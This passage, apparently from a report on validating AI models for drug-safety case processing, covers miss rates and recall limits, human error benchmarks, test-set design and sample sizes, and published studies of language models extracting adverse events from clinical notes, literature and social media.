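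If the model misses each report independently with a probability of 20%, the average gap between recorded reports grows from 2 to 2.5 months, and the mean wait grows from 6 to 7.5 months. In general, the mean wait is six months divided by the recall.

| Recall for this reaction | Mean wait for the third recorded report | Chance of waiting more than a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months | 6% |
| 80% | 7.5 months | 14% |
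| 50% | 12 months | 42% |
| 0% | The review never starts | 100% |

Random misses therefore do limited damage when recall is high, because the next report makes up for the lost one. To see how a delay affects patients, suppose 120,000 people start Velmarin each year, one in 20,000 has liver failure, and doctors report every case, which produces the six reports a year. A drop in recall from 100% to 50% delays the review by six months on average, and three more patients have liver failure in that time. If doctors report only one case in ten, six reports a year represent 60 patients with liver failure, 30 of them during a six-month delay.

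The last row of the table shows a different kind of failure, in which a model misses every report of one reaction. This can happen because doctors describe the reaction in unusual words, or because it resembles a symptom of the disease that the drug treats. Missing all six reports barely lowers average recall, because they are only 0.03% of the company's 20,000 serious reports. A model with 99.9% recall misses 20 reports a year, so it could overlook three such reactions completely. Another model with 98% recall misses 400, but it might spread them evenly and delay every review by only a few days. The second model is safer for signal detection, although its average recall is lower. An acceptance limit should therefore include both an overall recall and a minimum recall for groups of reports that the model might miss together, such as those in one language, from one type of reporter or about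 one organ.

### Human error rates as a benchmark

People also miss reports and fill in fields wrongly, so their performance is an obvious point of comparison. CIOMS says that acceptance criteria should take human performance into account, and that a company must consider a manual step where a model cannot match it. In manufacturing, the draft Annex 22 requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces.

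Published human error rates come mostly from related tasks. In a check of cancer trial data, *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* found 36 errors in 7,686 key data points (0.47%) and 109 in 59,261 supporting data points (0.18%). But 30 of the 36 key errors were in the reporting of serious adverse events, a rate of 5% across the 571 events. A company that took 0.47% as the human error rate would therefore underestimate errors in the work that matters most for drug safety by a factor of about ten. Trial sites also work under closer supervision than hospital wards that report to a company voluntarily, so these rates may not apply to spontaneous reports.

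An error rate also depends on which fields the reviewers count. *Measuring and controlling medical record abstraction (MRA) error rates* describes a study in which staff copied data from medical records into forms. The 215 checked cases had 48,880 fields, but only 18,843 of them contained an entry. If reviewers had found 200 errors, for example, the rate would have been 0.4% of all fields or 1.1% of the completed ones. A supplier that divides its model's errors by all fields and the staff's errors by completed fields can make a model that is only as accurate as the staff look much better.

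Some human errors are elementary. *Quality of Reports on Drug Toxicity in Eudravigilance* found that reports in the European database very often listed the patient's underlying illness, or the reason for taking the drug, as an adverse event. A single physician scored the reports, so the study is better evidence that such errors are common than of their exact frequency.

Human performance also varies by reporter and year. *Pillars and Pitfalls of the New Pharmacovigilance Legislation* examined how often reports failed to correctly classify abuse, misuse, overdose, medication errors and occupational exposure. The odds of such an error fell by about 25% a year between 2012 and 2017. The study found no such errors in company reports, while the odds were about 25 times higher when the reporter was a patient. The confidence interval for that comparison is about 2 to 450, so the direction of the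 effect is more credible than its size.

Experts often disagree about the right answer when a field calls for judgement. In *Prevalence and consequences of patient safety incidents in general practice*, a Dutch study of medical records, reviewers agreed in 82% to 86% of cases on whether a preventable adverse event had occurred. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because two reviewers who usually answer "no" will often give the same answer. Kappa corrects for this, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.58 for whether an event had occurred and 0.63 for the severity of harm. It is therefore not sensible to require a model to agree with one reviewer 99% of the time on such questions. A company can instead set a strict error limit for cases on which several experts agree and send disputed cases to a person.

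A company still has to measure its own staff's recall when they sort a mailbox or set seriousness flags on spontaneous reports, because none of these figures covers those tasks. ICON6 gives an idea of the effort involved. Checking the trial data against the original records took 594 working days on site for 486 patients.

The argument for the "as good as people" standard is that patients lose nothing when an equally good process replaces the old one. A company that insists on near perfection may keep a manual process that misses more cases than the model it rejected. This argument is convincing for patient weight and similar fields, where errors are visible and easy to correct.

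Human performance is a weaker standard for a model that closes reports. Ten case processors misread different messages, so one may recognise what another would have missed, whereas a single model applies the same blind spot to the whole mailbox. The model can therefore match the staff's average recall and still have a worse pattern of misses. The standard is also too low if the manual process is poor. If Velmarin's overworked staff found 85% of serious cases, a model that found 86% would pass, yet the company would still miss one serious case in seven. And when a second automated reading of each message costs almost nothing, the company can no longer use the cost of staff time to justify the old miss rate.

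The model should at least match human performance in each important group of reports. For serious reports that nobody will reread, the limit based on costs should apply whenever it is stricter.

### The black swan argument

Both benchmarks rely on past cases, and the most important report may resemble none of them. Kjoersvik and Bate (2022), in *Black Swan Events and Intelligent Automation for Routine Safety Surveillance*, use Nassim Taleb's term "black swan" for a new and unexpected link between a medicine and a harm that greatly changes the balance of benefit and risk. Taleb used the term for an event that nobody expected, that has extreme consequences and that people afterwards explain as if it had been predictable. Kjoersvik and Bate worry that a program trained on earlier reports may smooth away the first signs of such an event as noise.

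Automated processing could remove or distort important safety information before any analyst sees the data. A duplicate checker might mistake a sudden cluster of very similar reports for copies of one case. An error checker might "correct" an extreme dose that the patient really took, and a privacy filter might delete a detail that explained the reaction.

Kjoersvik and Bate nevertheless think automation can cope with many black swans, because a medical surprise need not produce unusual data. The stomach drug cisapride turned out to disturb the heart rhythm. Doctors at the time found the link implausible, but a program could have processed the reports normally, because they described a well-known heart problem in familiar terms and only their number was unusual. The heart drug practolol was a harder case because it caused a previously unknown syndrome, including a scarring inflammation in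 the abdomen, and the early reports were non-specific. Reports of suspected autoimmune disorders in people with silicone breast implants arrived late or not at all, so no method of processing them could have helped.

For cases like practolol, they recommend that a model state its confidence and be able to return "requires human review" instead of an answer. They also suggest running two algorithms that work as differently as possible, penalizing missed rare events more heavily during training, and sending cases to people when incoming data begin to change. At a minimum, they say, signal detection should be as likely to find a new problem, and to find it as quickly, as it would be with more manual processing.

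This is an opinion article without an experiment, and its authors work for the drug companies MSD and GSK. It also predates the wide use of large language models, which have learned from far more than old case reports and may recognise a description that no case processor has seen. But they still generate likely text, so they may replace an unusual account with a familiar diagnosis.

The main reply to the black swan worry is that manual processing doesn't guarantee that such events will be identified either. Kjoersvik and Bate themselves are not certain that it has always helped. *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?* adds that growing volumes make it harder to rely on manual review alone, and that the resulting delays and errors can endanger patients.

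In the delay example, a model without a backlog can be safer than staff even if it recognises fewer reports. Suppose that staff recognise 90% of the reports of an unfamiliar reaction but have a two-month backlog, which would itself break the 15-day deadline. The mean wait for a review is then about 8.7 months. A model that recognises 80% of the reports and has no backlog shortens the mean wait to 7.5 months. The two processes have equal waits when the model recognises about 69% of the reports. Below that level the overloaded staff are safer, and a model that recognises none of the reports will never start a review.

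## How to test a model on rare serious cases

An error limit is useful only if the company can show that its model stays within it, which gets harder as the target cases get rarer. Noren and colleagues' guide to testing models on rare cases covers hand-written rules, older machine learning and language models that sort text into categories. Reviewers should examine how the developers framed the problem and built the test set, whether the statistics take prevalence into account, how robust the model is, and how it fits into people's work. The guide also includes a checklist for buyers and developers and a structured examination of individual cases, because the total number of missed reports doesn't show whether they were obscure or obvious.

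### Preparing the test

The company first writes down the intended use, which FDA's draft calls the context of use. This determines which reports belong in the test. As CIOMS points out, a model meant to recognise adverse events in any free text needs to be tested on reports about many medicines, from patients and professionals, in all relevant languages.

Human assessors then follow annotation rules to decide the right answer for each test report. If a daughter writes that the hospital "kept Dad in overnight" after his first Velmarin tablet, assessors may disagree on whether a night under observation is an admission. Unless a rule settles this, the model's score will depend partly on who read the report. A company that wants to reuse the seriousness flags in its own database has to check that staff set them under the same rules. CIOMS advises leaving out old annotations that follow outdated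 principles.

The company scores the model against a reference standard made up of the assessors' answers. One assessor is not enough, because even a small error rate badly distorts the score when targets are rare. Suppose 300 of 30,000 mailbox messages describe a serious event. If a single assessor wrongly marks 0.5% of the other 29,700 as serious, the reference standard gains about 150 false targets. A perfect model would then seem to miss a third of the messages marked serious.

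Two assessors should read each message independently, without seeing the model's output, and a third should settle their disagreements. If the company cannot afford to have every message read twice, the second assessor can read every message that the first marked as serious and a random sample of the rest.

Before anyone opens the test set, the team freezes everything that could change an answer: the model version, the prompt (the instructions the model receives), the settings, the score threshold and any program that processes the output. Noren, head of research at Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), says in the centre's podcast interview *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 2* that users of a very critical system should look for a way to control when the supplier updates the model.

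The team then runs the test once. If it reads the misses, improves the prompt and runs the same test again, the second score is not independent evidence. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a prompt, each with a true miss rate of 1%, on a test that allows no misses in 300 serious cases. Each version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 64%. Prompt versions tend to share errors, so the real chance would be lower, but the team would still be choosing the luckiest version. The team therefore needs new test cases after a failed test.

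### How many serious cases the test needs

Suppose the model misses none of n serious cases. The 95% upper bound on its miss rate is the rate p at which such a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, the example company needs about 300 serious cases and no misses to show a miss rate below 1%. If 1% of messages are serious, it has to draw about 30,000 messages at random to find that many. A limit of 0.1% takes 3,000 serious cases, and the 0.01% limit for closing reports unread takes 30,000, more than the company receives in a year. The seriousness flag is easier to test because one in five of the company's reports is serious, so 1,500 random reports contain about 300 serious ones.

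A test with few cases gives only a rough estimate of a model's miss rate. *Developing EMR-based algorithms to Identify hospital adverse events*, a study protocol, describes a planned review of 10,000 patient charts to obtain at least ten cases of each adverse event with a prevalence above 0.1%. Even if an algorithm found all ten cases of one event, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%.

A test that allows no misses rejects many good models. A model that misses only one serious case in 1,000 on average has about a 26% chance of missing at least one in a test of 300. The company can reduce this risk by testing more cases and allowing a few misses, provided it sets both numbers before testing begins.

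| Misses allowed | Serious cases needed to show a miss rate below 1% | Chance that a model with a true miss rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% |

These calculations assume that the test cases are independent and resemble the reports the model will process in use. Testing a model on three hundred reports of one familiar reaction gives little evidence of how it handles other reactions, and several copies of one patient's report count as one case.

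### How enriched test sets distort precision and recall

Reading 30,000 messages to find 300 serious ones takes a lot of work, so developers often use an enriched test set, with extra serious cases added. This raises the measured precision even if the model behaves the same way. For example, a model with 95% recall and 95% specificity (the share of non-serious messages it correctly leaves unflagged) would have a precision of about 16% on the original 30,000 messages, but 95% on a test set in which half the messages are serious.

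| In 10,000 messages | Half are serious | 1% are serious |
|---|---|---|
| Serious messages | 5,000 | 100 |
| Serious messages found | 4,750 | 95 |
| False alarms | 250 | 495 |
| Precision | 95% | 16% |

A supplier could truthfully report 95% precision from the first test, and the buyer's staff would then find that five of every six alerts are false. In the interview, Noren predicts many disappointments of this kind and recommends a pilot study on the buyer's own data.

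The tester can correct precision by weighting. If the test set contains all 100 serious messages and a random 100 of the 9,900 others, each message in that random sample counts as 99. Five false alarms in the sample then represent 495 in the mailbox, which gives the correct precision of 16%. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) applies this method to money-laundering data. Its enriched set has two legitimate transactions for each illicit one, so a program that flags every transaction has a precision of 33.3% on it. Weighting corrects this to 0.123%, the program's precision on the full data.

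Weighting does not make a small sample more informative. With five false alarms among 100 non-serious messages, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 11.3%, so precision could be anywhere from 8% to 37%. Another option is to run the model on a large random sample and have assessors check every message it flags. CIOMS notes that this method gives a reliable precision figure for that one model but cannot estimate recall, because nobody reads the unflagged messages.

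Enrichment can also inflate recall, and weighting cannot correct this if the developers chose the target cases by keyword. Suppose they search the mailbox for "hospital", "intensive care" and "died", and these words occur in 80 of the 100 serious messages. The model finds 79 of those 80 but only 11 of the other 20, which describe the event in less obvious words. Its true recall is 90%, but its recall on the keyword-selected cases is 99%, because the search left out the messages the model misses most often. Noren and colleagues name a lack of difficult positive cases as one of the main pitfalls in testing for rare events.

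A safer design divides all messages into groups by how likely they are to be serious, draws a random sample from every group, including the least likely, and weights the results. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested this approach in a simulation, because few paragraphs in the bank's interview notes concerned its target topic, wages. Grouped sampling and plain random sampling both gave recall estimates close to the true 95%, but the grouped estimates varied less (a spread of 1.4 percentage points, against 3.4). The advantage shrinks if many target cases are in the least likely group, where each case found has a very large weight.

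### Three evaluations from pharmacovigilance

Noren and colleagues apply their principles to three systems, which differ in how rare the target is and how the testers dealt with that.

The first system uses rules to find reports about pregnancy in VigiBase, which is difficult because the international reporting format has no dedicated field for pregnancy. To measure recall, UMC's researchers removed reports about men aged 18 or over and anyone aged 45 or over, which raised the share of pregnancy reports without favoring those that were easy to find. Assessors then read all 7,874 remaining reports in the sample and found 253 pregnancies. To measure precision, the researchers took a separate random sample of 30,000 reports and checked those that the rules flagged. According to UMC's *Pregnancy algorithm*, the rules find 75% of pregnancy cases, and 92% of the reports they flag are correct. Recall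 rises to 91% for reports that arrived in the standard E2B format, so a company that receives many older or non-standard reports should not rely on that figure.

The second system detects duplicate reports by combining machine learning with probabilistic record linkage, which estimates from the similarity of two records whether they describe the same patient. Random sampling doesn't work for testing this system because so few pairs are duplicates. CIOMS calculates that if 10% of the reports in a database of one million have a duplicate, a randomly chosen pair has a 1 in 10 million chance of being one. Testers have to find likely pairs another way, and their method may miss the same unusual duplicates as the system they are testing.

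The third system removes people's names from the free text of side-effect reports. Meldau, Bista and colleagues (2024), in *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, used BERT, an older kind of language model, to label each word rather than write text. They tested it on 5,042 randomly chosen reports from the UK's Yellow Card scheme, only 71 of which contained a name. The model found 155 of 179 name words, a recall of 87%, and 55% of the words it flagged were names. It wrongly flagged 0.05% of the other words.

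Recall differs when it is measured per report. The model fully protected 58 of the 71 reports (82%) and left at least one part of a name visible in the other 13. Because there are so few reports, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 89%. An expert read all 13 failures and judged that the visible name could identify a person directly in one, could do so together with other details in two, and was unlikely to identify anyone in ten, for instance because only initials remained. CIOMS similarly contrasts a missed "AF", which even a specialist may be unable to classify as initials or an abbreviation for atrial fibrillation, with a missed full name after "Mr", which would undermine users' trust.

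The name study also shows why the data should match the intended use. When Meldau and colleagues trained the model only on hospital records, its recall on Yellow Card reports was 66%. Adding Yellow Card reports to the training data raised recall to 87%, entirely through better recognition of short items such as initials.

### Choosing scores that fit the decision

The F1 score is a poor guide to the harm that errors cause, and a poor way to compare results across test sets because it changes with prevalence. In the money-laundering data, the program that flags everything has an F1 of 50% on the enriched set and 0.246% on the full data. When Meldau and colleagues added hand-written rules to their model, it caught one surname that the model alone had missed, but precision fell from 55% to 26% and F1 from 67% to 40%. The drop in F1 does not show whether protecting one more surname is worth the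 extra blacked-out words, because that depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

A company should report the number of misses with its upper bound, the precision at real prevalence, and the workload the alerts create. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, recommends similar measures for rare laboratory errors, including the number of alerts per specimen tested and the time staff spend reviewing those alerts.

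MedDRA coding needs a different kind of score because more than one term can be right. CIOMS warns against automatically counting a term close to the reference answer as an error. Counting every nearby term as correct would be just as misleading, since "liver disorder" would then pass for "acute hepatic failure". Assessors can avoid both mistakes by listing the acceptable terms for each test report before they see the model's choice. For the nurse's patient, the list might look like this:

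| Model's term | Score |
|---|---|
| Acute hepatic failure | Best term |
| Hepatic failure | Acceptable |
| Liver disorder | Too vague |
| Hepatitis | Wrong, because the email does not mention inflammation |

The company then reports the share of best terms, the share of best or acceptable terms, and the vague and wrong terms separately. It should also count omitted and repeated events. Two researchers checked the dataset in *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* by hand and sorted the extracted events into correct, incorrect, missing, duplicate and triplicate. They caution that near matches in MedDRA can introduce ambiguity that an overall accuracy figure does not reveal.

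### Repeatability over identical runs

Generative language models usually choose each word fragment partly at random, so the same email may receive a different flag on a second run. CIOMS treats output stability as a separate performance measure. It adds that fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random choices, can make results repeatable without making the system more stable. The European label dataset's developers set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero. This setting reduces variation on a hosted service but does not always eliminate it, so a company still has to measure it.

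To test whether the system's flags are stable, the team runs the frozen system several times on each test report and counts the reports whose flag changes. The team should give the result for serious reports separately. If the flag changes for 20 of 100 serious reports and for none of the 9,900 others, the flags are stable for 99.8% of all reports but for only 80% of the serious ones.

Running the model five times on 300 serious cases still tests only 300 cases, so the rule of three applies to 300, not 1,500. A few runs will also not reveal every unstable answer. If the model misses a particular report one time in ten, there is a 59% chance that it flags the report in all five runs. If the company plans to run the model three times on each report in practice and flag the report whenever any run does, it must test that whole procedure.

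### Subgroups to report

To check the minimum recall it has set for groups of reports, the company should report the seriousness flag's recall at least by:

- language, including reports that reached the model through machine translation;
- type of reporter, because patients describe events in everyday words and doctors use abbreviations;
- age of the drug, because the model may never have encountered the name or the typical reactions of a new product;
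- vaccines, which mostly go to healthy people and can produce many reports within a few weeks;
- seriousness criterion, because "otherwise medically important" requires more judgement than a death.

A model's accuracy can also depend on how common the event is. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested how often language models ranked the right rare disease first. Accuracy was highest for diseases that affect between 1 and 9 people in 100,000 and fell to nearly zero for the rarest. Diagnosis is a different task from sorting reports, but the result is a good reason to test rare reactions separately. The study also found that the models do badly on diseases of unknown prevalence, so counting these among the more common ones distorts the comparison. They should be a separate group. In simulations of methods for detecting drug interactions, *Exploring the impact of design criteria for reference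 sets on performance evaluation* found that restricting the test to common events can change which method looks best.

The rule of three applies within each subgroup. If the test contains 40 serious reports in Finnish and the model finds them all, its miss rate for Finnish could still be 7%. The company can draw extra Finnish reports, but it must give them less weight in the overall result. If it cannot find enough, it can leave Finnish reports to people.

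### Test cases that the model has already seen

The public text used to train language models may contain the test cases or their answers, a problem called leakage. *BioDEX* (2023), a benchmark for extracting side effects from medical articles, pairs articles from the Medline index with the FAERS reports that cite them. Both sources are public, so a model's training data may include the article, the report or both. A high score could then partly reflect memorization, which will not help with new cases. A company's own old cases carry a similar risk, because FDA publishes the coded events and outcomes of the reports it receives.

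Drug labels and journals in the training data are a less obvious source of leakage. A model that has learned that cisapride disturbs the heart rhythm may flag a vague report of fainting as serious because the report names the drug. Its success with such cases is weak evidence of how it would have treated the first cisapride reports, before anyone knew of the danger. CIOMS notes the same difficulty with human experts, who cannot forget past signals.

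The best protection against memorized answers is to test on unpublished reports that arrived after the model's training cutoff. For tests of signal detection, the European label dataset gives the date on which each of 110,823 drug and event pairs entered the label, so a tester can select pairs added after the cutoff. This protection is incomplete, because articles may have discussed a reaction years before it reached the label. The tester can also replace the drug's name with an invented one and run the report again. If the flag changes, the model was relying on what it had learned about the drug.

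Test data can also leak within the company, such as when an engineer uses a test report as an example in the prompt, or when one of two reports about the same patient is used for development and the other for testing. CIOMS adds that scores can be too optimistic if the development and test data cover the same few drugs but the model will later have to handle many more.

### A one-page test plan for the seriousness flag

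The plan below is for the same example company, whose limit for serious reports marked as non-serious is 0.1%. To show that the model alone meets this limit, the company would have to test it on 3,000 serious reports without a miss. Under the plan, a case processor instead checks every report the model marks as non-serious. The model may miss up to 2% of serious reports, and processors must catch at least 95% of those misses, which keeps the combined miss rate within 2% × 5% = 0.1%. The company tests each requirement at 95% confidence, so it can be at least 90% confident that both are met. Processors may read more carefully during a test than on an ordinary day, which would make their measured catch rate too high.

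| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Intended use | The model marks valid reports as serious or non-serious and so sets the order of work. A processor checks each non-serious flag against the source on the same day. |
| Test reports | 5,000 drawn at random from reports that arrived after the model's training data end, one per patient. About 1,000 will be serious. |
| Reference standard | Two assessors apply written rules without seeing the model's output, and a third settles disagreements. At three minutes per reading, the first two need 500 hours. |
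| Frozen before the test | Model version, prompt, settings, threshold and output processing. |
| Limit for misses | At most 12 in 1,000 serious reports, which puts the upper bound just below 2%. |
| Limit for false alarms | At most 365 in 4,000 non-serious reports, which puts the upper bound below 10%. |
| Test of the processors | They receive 93 serious reports that the model missed during development, mixed with non-serious ones, and may overlook one at most. |
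| Comparison with staff | The company scores its staff's original flags on the same 5,000 reports. The model and processors together must do at least as well. |
| Subgroups | At least 150 serious reports for each main language, type of reporter, new drugs and vaccines, with extra random draws where necessary. At most two misses per 150, which keeps the upper bound below 5%. |
| Repeatability | Five runs on every report. The first run counts towards the limits above. The flag may change for at most 1% of serious reports. |
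| Reading of cases | A safety physician reads every miss, every serious report whose flag changed, and 50 correct flags. |
| Decision | If the model fails a subgroup limit, people set the flag for that subgroup. If it fails any other limit, the company does not deploy it, and a revised version needs a new set of test reports. |

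## What published studies show about extracting adverse events from text

The company in the example has a test plan but no results yet, so it can use published studies to learn which errors to expect and how far to trust a supplier's headline figure. Most of these studies concern extraction, in which a model lists the adverse events in free text, usually with the drugs involved. Researchers have tested judgements of seriousness and causality separately from extraction.

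Extraction scores range from below 50% to 100%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers defined success. Suppose a hospital note says that a patient on Velmarin developed a rash, vomiting and raised liver enzymes, and a model lists only the rash. If the researchers score whole notes, the model is correct because it identified that the note describes an adverse event. If they score individual events, it found one of three, and if they require every detail to match, it failed.

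### Case documents: the GPT-4 trial in the CIOMS report

The test closest to a company's daily work is a use case in the CIOMS report. A drug company tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could fill in the fields of a case report from clinical study documents, scientific articles, and reports from patient support programmes, through which companies help people use a medicine. Simpler software that searches for predefined types of information, such as countries and reporters' qualifications, had not consistently improved this work.

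The company built a three-step process around GPT-4. First, a program converted de-identified documents into a uniform format. GPT-4 then filled in a template that listed the fields and gave hints about where in the document to find each value. Finally, another program matched the answers to the permitted values for fields with a fixed list. Staff saw the result next to a copy of the source with the extracted terms highlighted.

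The team gave every field a match score and averaged the scores over the cases of each type. The averages ranged from 85% to 100% for clinical study cases, from 60% to 100% for patient support programmes, and from 67% to 100% for literature, though there were too few articles for a sound statistical evaluation. CIOMS doesn't report recall or precision. It also doesn't say which fields scored 60%, and a score that low would be much more serious for the adverse event itself than for a batch number.

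The company randomly assigned four experienced professionals to process cases either from scratch or with the fields already filled in by the model. It estimated that the model saved 39% of working time, or about 20 minutes per case, which implies that a case took about 51 minutes by hand. On average, each case had 69.4 extracted data points, and staff corrected 2.4 of them.

That is an error rate of about 3.5% per field. If errors fell on fields independently, the share of cases without any error would be

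(1 − 2.4/69.4)^69.4 ≈ 9%,

so about 91 of every 100 cases would need at least one correction. In practice errors tend to cluster, since one badly scanned page can spoil many fields. A hundred cases with 240 errors between them could, at the extreme, consist of 90 perfect cases and ten with 24 errors each. The published average fits both patterns. For 95% of cases to be free of independent errors, the field error rate would have to be about 0.07%, a fiftieth of the rate in the trial.

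The average error rate is also a poor measure of the errors that matter most. If the model left out the only serious event in one case out of 50, that would be one error in about 3,470 fields. The rate would rise by only 0.03 percentage points, for example from 3.46% to 3.49%, which is easy to miss.

Counting corrections also misses any errors that the staff did not notice. A professional who trusts a neatly completed form may overlook a missing event, and the case then counts as correct and quick. With only four participants, differences in working speed could also explain part of the time saving. The company had people check every output, and CIOMS describes the project as a proof of concept. Its results support using a model to prepare a form for a case processor, but they provide no evidence about what would happen if the processor stopped checking.

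### Clinical notes: finding the event

Hospital notes are harder to read than most case documents because many of the drugs they mention caused no harm and many of the symptoms had other causes. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Framework for Adverse Drug Event Identification Using Large Language Models*, tested DeepSeek-V3, Baidu's ERNIE 3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o on Chinese hospital notes. They focused on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a library for solved examples that resemble the new text and adds them to the prompt. Their program retrieved the five closest examples from a library of 5,144 annotated notes.

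The test set contained 2,510 notes, of which 1,228 described an adverse event. A fourth model generated draft answers, and clinical pharmacists corrected them. Pairs of reviewers agreed well (a kappa of 0.86), but they had started from the same draft answers. The reference standard may therefore omit events that the fourth model missed, which would inflate the tested models' measured recall.

GPT-4o's recall depended heavily on the prompt. With a bare instruction, it recognised 64% of the notes that described an event. Written rules, such as to ignore reactions that a doctor was only trying to prevent, raised this to 70%, and the retrieved examples raised it to 92%. A buyer therefore cannot judge a product's recall well just by knowing which model it uses.

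DeepSeek-V3 with retrieval had the best overall score. Ma and colleagues also ran it on uncurated notes, about 4.6% of which described an adverse event. A note counted as found under their loosest rule if the model's answer overlapped with the correct one, and under their strictest only if every sentence, drug and reaction matched.

| Test of DeepSeek-V3 with retrieval | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
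| Half the notes describe an event, any overlap counts | 95% | 98% |
| Half the notes describe an event, exact match required | 55% | 97% |
| 4.6% describe an event, any overlap counts | 94% | 72% |
| 4.6% describe an event, exact match required | 55% | 59% |

Precision fell from 98% to 72% because a smaller share of the notes described an event. The model wrongly flagged just under 2% of event-free notes in both tests. In 1,000 uncurated notes, it would find about 43 of the 46 with an event and raise 17 false alarms. These precision figures count only flags on event-free notes as errors, so they don't change if the model correctly flags a note but adds a second reaction that the note doesn't describe.

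The second test has two problems. The researchers say they drew its notes at random from 19,983 raw records. But at least 2,789 of those records (14%) described an event, so random draws could not have averaged 4.6%. Either the researchers fixed the share or some of the published counts are wrong. The raw records also included the notes in the library, and the paper does not describe removing them. If a test note was also in the library, the program could have given the model the correct answer. Ma and colleagues acknowledge a risk of leakage, since the library and the test notes came from the same source, and call for tests at other institutions.

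### Clinical notes: linking the event to a drug

A case report must include the suspect drug as well as the event. A May 2026 preprint, *Relationship Extraction for Adverse Drug Events in Clinical Notes*, tested how well language models link the two, using 505 inpatient notes from a 2018 research competition and notes from 2,555 outpatient visits to an academic medical centre in New England. It compared GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3, along with versions the researchers had trained further on examples. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of 0.524, against 0.381 for GPT-4o-mini. If GPT-4o's precision and recall were equal, it found about half of the true drug-event pairs, and about half of the pairs it reported were correct.

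The same model, when given retrieved examples, had an F1 of 0.95 in the Chinese study. The two results do not conflict, because Ma and colleagues gave credit for any overlap within a note, while the preprint scored drug-event pairs. The notes and prompts also differed, so it is unknown how much each difference contributed to the gap.

*Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events* (Katz, Dhankar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop within one set of 1,085 annotated primary care notes from Manitoba, Canada, 355 of which described an event. The best system for sorting whole notes had an average F1 of 0.73, and the one with the highest recall found 76% of the notes with an event. F1 fell to 0.455 when the task was to extract events and match them to drugs, and the matching was the weakest part.

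These scores are modest partly because the models were small and the task was difficult. The annotators, two pharmacy students working together, marked even events that the doctor had not linked to any drug. A greater concern for drug safety is how the researchers found their notes. They searched pharmacy records for patients aged 55 or over who had started a second drug of the same class soon after the first, since a side effect is a common reason to switch. Patients who died of a reaction before they could collect a second drug would not appear in this search, so the test set leaves out some of the most serious cases.

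### Reactions to cancer immunotherapy

Several groups have studied immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that can cause the immune system to attack the patient's colon, liver, lungs or heart. Software for finding these reactions in clinical notes used to need tuning to one drug and one hospital's records (VUMC News, *AI finds drug safety signals in clinical notes*, 2026). General-purpose language models might make this tuning unnecessary.

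*irAE-GPT* (2026) tested GPT models on the records of 442 patients from three institutions, using manually identified reactions as the reference standard. According to the review *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* (2025), GPT-4o found 74% to 88% of the reactions, depending on the institution, and correctly ruled out 85% to 94% of those that had not occurred. Its precision was only moderate because it reported too many reactions, often real symptoms that the notes did not attribute to the immunotherapy. F1 scores also varied by organ, with 0.81 to 0.85 for the digestive system and a perfect 1.0 for blood disorders. The perfect score may be based on few patients, since blood disorders were not among the four most common reactions.

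*Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* summarises another comparison, which found a recall of about 95% and a specificity of about 94% per hospital encounter, but a precision of only about 15%. These figures imply that roughly one encounter in 90 involved a reaction the model was meant to detect. A reviewer would open six or seven flagged records to find one true case. That is acceptable if the model only selects records for a person to read, as the review recommends, but not if its flags go straight into a safety database.

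### Scientific literature

Companies must also watch the medical literature for case reports. Glaser, Raghu and colleagues at GSK reported the best figures of any study in this section in *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications* (August 2026). They gave an unnamed commercial model 89 abstracts and the corresponding full articles, all of which a literature specialist had already assessed. The model made no errors in identifying reportable adverse events, pregnancy information and possible signals. All its summaries of the abstracts were satisfactory, as were 84 of its 89 summaries of the full articles. The other five failed because the software could not properly read complex tables.

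Perfect recall on so few articles leaves room for a high error rate. The exact form of the rule of three gives these upper bounds:

| What the model looked for | Articles that contained it | Missed | Upper bound on the miss rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable adverse event | 25 | 0 | 11% |
| Pregnancy information | 7 | 0 | 35% |
| Possible safety signal | 29 | 0 | 10% |

The sample also had a higher share of abstracts containing an adverse event (28%) than many literature searches return. Glaser and colleagues do not describe a separate set of articles for developing the prompts. If they refined the prompts on the same 89 articles, the results are too optimistic.

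The study compares 30 minutes of computing with an estimated 890 minutes of manual review and reports a theoretical saving of about 97%. This figure leaves out the time people would spend checking the model's answers. The study also suggests that companies could eventually stop having people review every article, but its 25 articles with an adverse event are far too few to justify that.

Researchers at FDA and in Taiwan studied a similar task in *Assessing the performance of large language models in literature screening for pharmacovigilance* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024). They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 whether publications were relevant to the review of a safety signal, and reported 93% reproducibility. If 7% of answers changed between runs, a company that screens 10,000 articles a year would get inconsistent answers on 700 of them.

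### Social media and the wider evidence

Patients who write online use everyday language and often do not say when they took a drug. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning or In-Context Learning?*, Baroian (2025) tested several models on CADEC, an annotated collection of patient forum posts. GPT-4o did best after fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples). Without fine-tuning, a short prompt with a few examples worked better than a long one full of instructions. But Ma and colleagues found that extra rules generally helped, so a company cannot assume that a longer prompt is better or worse. CADEC has been available to researchers for years, so GPT-4o may have been trained on its posts.

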